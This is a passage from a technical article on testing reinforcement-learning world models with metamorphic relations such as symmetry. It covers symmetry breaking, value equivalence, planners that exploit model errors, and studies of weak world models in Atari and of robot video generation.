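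The advantage over the ordinary network depends on the environment having the symmetry. PushT has this symmetry away from the walls, but once the block touches a wall of the square arena, only quarter turns preserve the dynamics.

Wang also tested the models in an environment whose symmetry was broken. The models predicted the motion of three-dimensional point clouds, and Wang added a force along a fixed axis, similar to gravity. As the force grew, the equivariant model's error in new orientations rose from 0.30 to 0.94, then was between 0.86 and 0.90 at the two strongest settings. The model remained symmetric to within rounding error, so it would have passed a rotation test at every strength. The ordinary network still did worse at all 12 strengths, with errors from 1.3 to 2.4, but Wang trained only one pair of models at each.

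When the environment breaks a symmetry, passing the test is evidence of an error. If the true outcomes of a pair violate the relation by D, a model that satisfies the relation must be off by at least D/2 in one of the two cases. For example, if a steady wind adds 0.2 to the puck's velocity at every step, the true dynamics break the mirror relation by 0.4. A symmetric model that predicts v + u is off by 0.2 in both cases, and no symmetric model can have a smaller error in both.

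Creating test data by rotating recorded transitions would hide this problem. If the environment is not symmetric, the rotated outcomes are wrong, but an equivariant model's predictions are wrong in the same way. In Wang's experiment, with the force at half its maximum, the model scored 0.35 in familiar orientations. Rotating those test cases would have given 0.35 in every orientation, but new cases from the true dynamics gave 0.94.

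*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) names these situations. A model's symmetry is *correct* if the true function shares it and *incorrect* if the true function breaks it on inputs that occur. It is *extrinsic* if the transformed inputs never occur. An extrinsic symmetry can still help a model learn, but passing a test on such inputs is not evidence of accuracy on inputs the agent will meet.

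### Training on the relations

A developer who finds violations may want to train the model to satisfy the relation. One way is to add transformed copies of recorded transitions to the training data. Another is to penalise the discrepancy between the model's predictions.

The copies supply correct answers for the transformed cases if the relation is true. A penalty doesn't show which of two predictions is wrong. If a model predicts velocities of 1 and −0.6 where the correct values are 1 and −1, a penalty alone could move the predictions to 0.8 and −0.8. The mean squared error would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, but the first prediction, which was right, would now be wrong. Adding the recorded outcome of the first case and its mirror image would pull both predictions towards the correct values.

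Wang's results partly support both methods. In a two-dimensional task, an ordinary network's error in the worst new orientation was 67 times its error in familiar ones. Training on copies rotated through the full circle reduced the ratio to 1.06. In another experiment, a penalty removed 54% of the extra error in new orientations.

After either repair, the tester still doesn't know how accurate the model is in absolute terms. Once the discrepancy is near zero, nearly all the remaining error is the kind the test misses. A small discrepancy then shows that training met its target, much as a low error on training data does. In the bus-network surrogates, for example, training on disconnected stops fixed most such cases but almost no cases with a short stub of route attached.

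The tester can keep some of this information by leaving some relations and transformations out of training. When Wang trained on rotations covering only half the circle, errors were about 30 times as large in the other half. With a much larger network and 16 times as much data, the ratio rose to 49. Testing only the covered rotations would not have revealed this gap.

Discrepancies between latent codes can also be misleading after training. In a latent model that Wang used for planning, rotated copies reduced the extra control error in new orientations from 40% to 7%, but the latent discrepancy rose from about 4.4 to about 11. The test relied on the codes rotating in a particular way, but an ordinary network can predict well even if its codes don't.

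Training on a false relation can do wider damage. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) consider a robot whose rotated action would hit an obstacle. If training assumes rotational symmetry anyway, it introduces an error at that point, and learning then spreads the error to the values of other states. If the largest one-step error is δ, they prove that the resulting error in the optimal values is at most

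δ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, a one-step error of 0.1 could therefore cause an error of up to 10, though the actual error may be much smaller.

### What to combine with the tests

**Real transitions** reveal errors that satisfy the relations. They are also more useful for a model that passes. If the relation is true and g preserves distances, the error identity gives

|e(gs, ga)| ≤ |e(s, a)| + d.

Suppose a recording shows that a prediction was off by 3 centimetres, and the mirror discrepancy is 1 centimetre. The mirrored prediction is then off by at most 4 centimetres, and we can know this without recording the mirrored case. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* uses the same idea to extend error bounds to transformed scenes. In 14 checks, the error changed by a median of 1.1% and at most 4.1%.

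Comparing predictions with true outcomes also shows how far ahead a model is useful. Francisco and colleagues trained the TD-MPC2 agent on the pendulum. Ten steps ahead, its model scored 0.58 with their baseline settings, while a program that looked up the most similar recorded state scored 0.28. At 25 steps, the model scored about zero, no better than predicting that the pendulum stays still.

Metamorphic tests are still useful when known answers are available. Cho and colleagues found that testing language models against known answers detected more faults overall, but metamorphic tests detected some that this method missed.

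Comparing **independently trained models** can expose errors that vary between training runs. The half-discrepancy bound also applies when two models disagree about the same case. But models trained on the same flawed data, such as the recordings from the felt-covered table, may share an error.

Chang and colleagues use such a comparison to check whether the relation itself holds. They train one predictor with built-in symmetry and one without, and treat unusually large disagreements between the two as signs that the environment breaks the symmetry. Their agent then stops relying on the symmetry where those disagreements occur. The unconstrained predictor needs enough data to be accurate, since otherwise a disagreement may only reflect its lack of training.

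The models being compared should not all have the same built-in symmetry. Wang trained five predictors that shared an equivariant encoder, and rotating a scene left their disagreement unchanged. In a group of ordinary networks, rotation raised the disagreement more than sixfold. The shared encoder prevents false alarms if the symmetry is real, but if it is not, the predictors' disagreement will not reveal the error.

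Combining relations that miss different errors lets fewer wrong models pass. On the frictionless table, a model that predicts v + 1.1u passes the mirror test, and adding a constant to v changes its output by the right amount. Adding a constant to the push u exposes the error. Together, the three relations rule out every wrong model, because the two addition relations force the model to have the form v + u + k and the mirror relation forces k to be zero.

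Such a complete set is possible here because the relations amount to the whole law of motion. For the pendulum, the mirror and time-step relations hold at any strength of gravity, so no number of tests based on them can determine that strength, but a recording of one free swing can.

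## Does a broken relation predict a bad decision?

A world model can break a relation without reducing its agent's reward. The faulty corridor model from the section on values predicts that a step left from cell 3 leads to cell 4 instead of cell 2. If it also correctly predicts cell 4 for a step right, it fails the mirror test, because the two steps should end on opposite sides of the middle. But with equal rewards at both ends, the agent's score for a step left is still correct. If the agent steps left, it lands in cell 2 and leaves by the left exit just as quickly.

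### Errors that make no difference

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition of models that differ without affecting a planner. Take a policy and a function v that assigns a number to every state. In each state, calculate the average of

r + γv(s′),

the reward for one step plus the discounted number for the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same results in both models for every policy and function in the sets. If the only function is the optimal value with two exits, the faulty corridor model is value equivalent to the real corridor. An agent that looks one step ahead and uses those values has the same choices to make as it would with a perfect model.

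Now suppose the agent has to reach cell 0. Cell 2 is then worth 0.9 and cell 4 is worth 0.729, so the two models are no longer equivalent. From cell 3, the faulty model predicts cell 4 for both actions, so the agent has no reason to prefer left. If it goes right, it turns back at cell 4, returns to cell 3 and faces the same tie, so it may never reach cell 0.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. For example, if an environment has seven states, two actions and known rewards, two policies (such as always left and always right) and seven linearly independent functions are enough to rule out every model except the true dynamics. A violation is therefore more likely to matter for an agent with many goals than for an agent with one. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence explains the success of agents such as MuZero.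 According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models that ignore irrelevant details can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity.

Low prediction error doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. It compared each model's *likelihood*, the probability the model assigned to the recorded outcomes, with the reward an agent earned by planning with that model. Agents tended to earn more when their model had a higher likelihood on recordings of expert runs. There was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data that covered the whole range of states.

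They then searched for small changes to one CartPole model that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the model's parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98 and slightly raised the likelihood. Since they looked for such a model on purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

### How planners find favourable errors

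A planner also searches through plans and selects the one with the highest predicted score. Suppose an ordinary plan for the lander is worth 5 points and the best plan is worth 10. The model scores nearly every plan correctly, but it overestimates one ordinary plan in 1,000 by 20 points. Its average error is only 0.02 points, and a test of 200 random plans has an 18% chance of including a faulty score.

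If the planner compares 300 independent candidates, the chance that at least one is overestimated is 26%. With 9,000 candidates, it is over 99.9%. An overestimated plan scores 25, so it beats every correctly scored plan, and the agent gets 5 points when it could have had 10. An underestimate of the same size would rarely matter, because it affects the choice only if the underestimated plan is one of the best.

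Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in released world models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They used the *cross-entropy method*, a common planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. In a task called Wall, the agent has to go through a door into another room. When they executed the current plan after each round, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

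The planner's final plan failed on 52% of the Wall problems that the planner had solved in at least one round. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this share ranged from 0% to 68% and was at least 14% in seven of them. The predicted cost was almost useless for telling failing plans from successful ones.

Tian, Wen and Li traced the Wall failures to faulty training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The model learned to predict half the true change in position, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Like the damped puck model, such a model could easily pass a mirror test.

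Their remedy is a consistency check inside the search. A small network estimates the total action between successive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions add up to a different total. This single-output rule raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%.

Across 14 settings, the check tended to help most where the planner lost the most solved problems, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Where the planner lost few, the check did not significantly improve success, and in one such setting success fell from 67% to 52%. Replanning can also hide these losses. Under the usual Wall protocol, which stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again, success was 88% without the check and 89% with it.

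### Strong Atari agents with weak world models

An agent can also play well with a poor world model. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents that learn from images: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. Each agent repeatedly plays the real game, updates its world model and improves its policy inside that model. In Pong, a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins, so the final point difference ranges from −21 to 21. The five agents performed about as well as the published versions.

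The researchers then froze the world models and had a separate policy, trained in real Pong, play inside them. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's model and reversed direction for no reason in the Simulus model. The player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's model, the ball and paddle interacted in impossible ways in the TWISTER model, and the STORM model failed to respond properly to actions. Rollouts from the agents' own policies had looked consistent, so the errors became visible only when a policy that acted differently was playing.

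Next, they trained policies from scratch entirely inside the frozen models, using each agent's own training method. The table shows average results over 20 episodes of real Pong.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that during normal training a world model only has to be accurate near the current policy's behaviour, and that new data from the real game keep correcting it. To test this, they froze the models at various stages and let the policies continue to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER showed a weaker effect, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results showed no consistent pattern, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

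Another experiment links errors in drawing the ball more directly to the score. The world models were retrained on fixed data with an extra penalty for drawing the ball wrongly, and the same kind of policy was then trained on images from each model. Scores improved for four of the five models, with Simulus rising from −16.8 to −5.1. STORM stayed at −21, perhaps because drawing the ball better does not fix a model that responds poorly to actions.

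The gap extended beyond Pong. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies scored lower than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. The researchers left out DIAMOND because it required too much computation. They trained each agent only once per game, and some of STORM's results look too extreme to come from ordinary inaccuracy. Its new policies scored exactly zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,800 points. These policies may have learned to repeat a useless action.

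This study did not use metamorphic relations, but it suggests that a model taken out of its agent could break many of them even though the agent plays well. Such violations are weak evidence about that agent's score, but they are a serious warning to anyone who wants to train a new policy in the model or use it to plan for a different goal. A tester who samples only from the agent's own play could wrongly approve a model that no other policy can use.

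### Encoding errors and dynamics errors

The effect of an error on control also depends on where the error occurs. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this in CartPole with a planner that used the exact simulator as its model. When they added noise to the simulated transitions, the reward fell as the rollouts became less accurate. When they kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder, the rollouts also became inaccurate, but the reward could stay high. One possible reason is that an encoding error gives every candidate plan the same wrong starting point, so the plans' ranking often stays the same. A metamorphic test that compares rollouts could fail in both cases.

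How far ahead the agent must plan also matters. In the experiment described earlier, the planner used only TD-MPC2's dynamics model. It had to plan at least 20 steps ahead to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. With that much planning, models trained on exact states earned about 900 points on each task, but models trained on images earned only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the pole. In Reacher, where a two-link arm moves to a target, planning one step ahead was enough to earn about 950 points with either kind of model.

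Better predictions did not always help. Giving the true velocities to LeWM, an image-based CartPole model, made its rollouts much more accurate, but its reward rose only from 151 to 178. The version trained on exact states earned 757. The improved rollouts were still too short to cover the whole swing.

They also examined one large TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks. The rank correlation between its reward on a task and the accuracy of its 30-step rollouts was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. In several walking tasks, the reward was close to the maximum even though the rollouts were almost worthless. In their three simpler environments, agents also earned high reward despite inaccurate rollouts on their own trajectories. Testing a model on states the agent visits therefore does not make its prediction errors a reliable guide to reward.

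### Consistent videos of robots

Some developers use video models to estimate how often a robot would succeed at a task, and inconsistent videos could distort these estimates. *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (Oh and Yun, 2026) proposes a score that needs no correct video for comparison. The score combines two single-output rules, which check across successive frames whether the scene keeps its 3D shape and whether its appearance changes smoothly.

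They generated 30 videos of a robot policy for each of five tasks and compared the 10 most consistent with the 10 least consistent. They generated another 10 videos per task without any selection. GPT-4o judged whether the robot succeeded in each video. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Real robot | Unselected videos | Least consistent | Most consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put eggplant into pot | 100 | 70 | 86 | 73 |
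| Lift eggplant | 75 | 74 | 84 | 64 |
| Put carrot on plate | 80 | 48 | 39 | 75 |
| Stack blue cup on pink cup | 45 | 63 | 72 | 79 |
| Put a cup on plate | 95 | 76 | 70 | 82 |
| Average | 79.0 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

The most consistent videos gave the best average estimate of the real success rate, but they showed no clear advantage on individual tasks. Their estimates were the closest for the carrot and for putting a cup on a plate, and the furthest off for lifting the eggplant and stacking cups. Their average was close partly because the stacking estimate, which was 34 points too high, offset estimates that were too low on other tasks. Ignoring the direction of the errors, they were off by 18 points on average, compared with 20 for unselected videos and 23 for the least consistent ones. The real rates come from only ten trials per task, so a difference of 2 points means little.

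Oh and Yun point out one reason for the poor result with the eggplant. If the robot misses the object entirely, nothing in the video gets distorted, so a failed attempt can look perfectly consistent.

Visual quality is not a reliable guide to control either. *WorldArena* (2026) rates generated robot videos on six aspects, including motion and physics. According to *Motubrain* (2026), the combined rating correlated at only 0.36 with success in planning actions. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) argues that a video can score highly without showing which action will complete the task.

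### From a violation to a loss of reward

A tester can make violations more informative by choosing source cases from the planner's searches, including the highest-scoring plans. In the lander example, a search over 9,000 candidates almost always selects a plan that the model overestimates. Testing that plan would therefore expose the error unless the model makes a similar mistake in the mirrored case. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies the same idea to training. Its method runs the planner's action sequences in a simulator and retrains the model on the results.

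The tester should also leave out inputs that the search can never propose. Zacher and Lienkamp note that a search limited to connected bus routes would never encounter some of the failures they found in their surrogates. They also caution that repairing those failures does not show that a search will choose better networks.

The next step is to check whether the violation changes the agent's choice. Suppose the lander's planner gives plan A 10 points and plan B 8. In the mirrored case, it gives the mirrored plans 7 and 8. The two scores for A should be equal but differ by 3, so at least one is off by 1.5 or more. The agent chooses A the first time and B the second, so one of those choices is wrong unless the plans are equally good. If B had scored 6 in both cases, the agent would have chosen A twice, even though its scores for A still differed by 3. A may still be the wrong choice both times,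 but this violation would not reveal it.

If the true values of the plans are Q_A and Q_B, switching between them costs the agent at least

|Q_A − Q_B|

in total over the two cases, compared with choosing the better plan both times. The tester can estimate this difference by running both plans in a simulator, or in the real environment if that is safe.

For a single prediction, the tester can use the agent's value estimate to convert a difference between states into a difference in value:

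γ |V̂(F̂(gs, ga)) − V̂(g F̂(s, a))|.

In the corridor, the faulty model predicts that a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, but reflecting its prediction for a step left gives cell 2. With two exits, these cells have the same value, so the discounted difference in value is zero. If the agent has to reach cell 0, the difference is 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.729), or about 0.15. The conversion is only as good as the value estimate, which may share the model's errors.

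Frequency matters as well. If a violation leads to a choice that costs Δ in value, and this happens with probability f at each step, the expected loss of discounted reward is

fΔ/(1 − γ).

If a violation causes a loss of 0.5 with a probability of 1% per step, and γ = 0.99, the agent's expected total discounted loss is 0.5. A violation causes no loss if it occurs only in states that the agent never reaches and its planner never considers.

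### Violation rates and return

No published study appears to have measured the correlation between a world model's violation rate and its agent's return. Lam and colleagues counted impossible predictions in Tug-of-War, but only for one game, which their agent lost.

The nearest evidence comes from *VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026), which multiplies three measures of a world model. The first is whether its rollouts stay accurate enough for the task, and the second is whether different actions lead to clearly different predictions. The third is how easily a search can exploit the model. The goal for this search is the state that a recorded expert action led to. If the search finds another action that the model scores as closer to the goal than the recorded one, the model must have mispredicted the recorded action's result. The more often this happens, the lower the score.

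Wu, Balestriero and Levine tested their score on versions of the models that they had not used to design it. Its rank correlation with planning success was 0.91 across three tasks. Differences between the tasks may account for part of this, but the correlations within each task were also high, between 0.72 and 0.84. In a fourth task, where a robot arm moves a cube, models with higher scores tended to do slightly worse. Success there depends on whether the gripper catches the cube, which the score doesn't measure.

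These measures use recorded outcomes, so the result does not directly apply to metamorphic relations. A comparable study of violations would need many trained versions of an agent, with violation rates measured on the states and plans that its planner considers. It should also test whether those rates predict return better than held-out error does.
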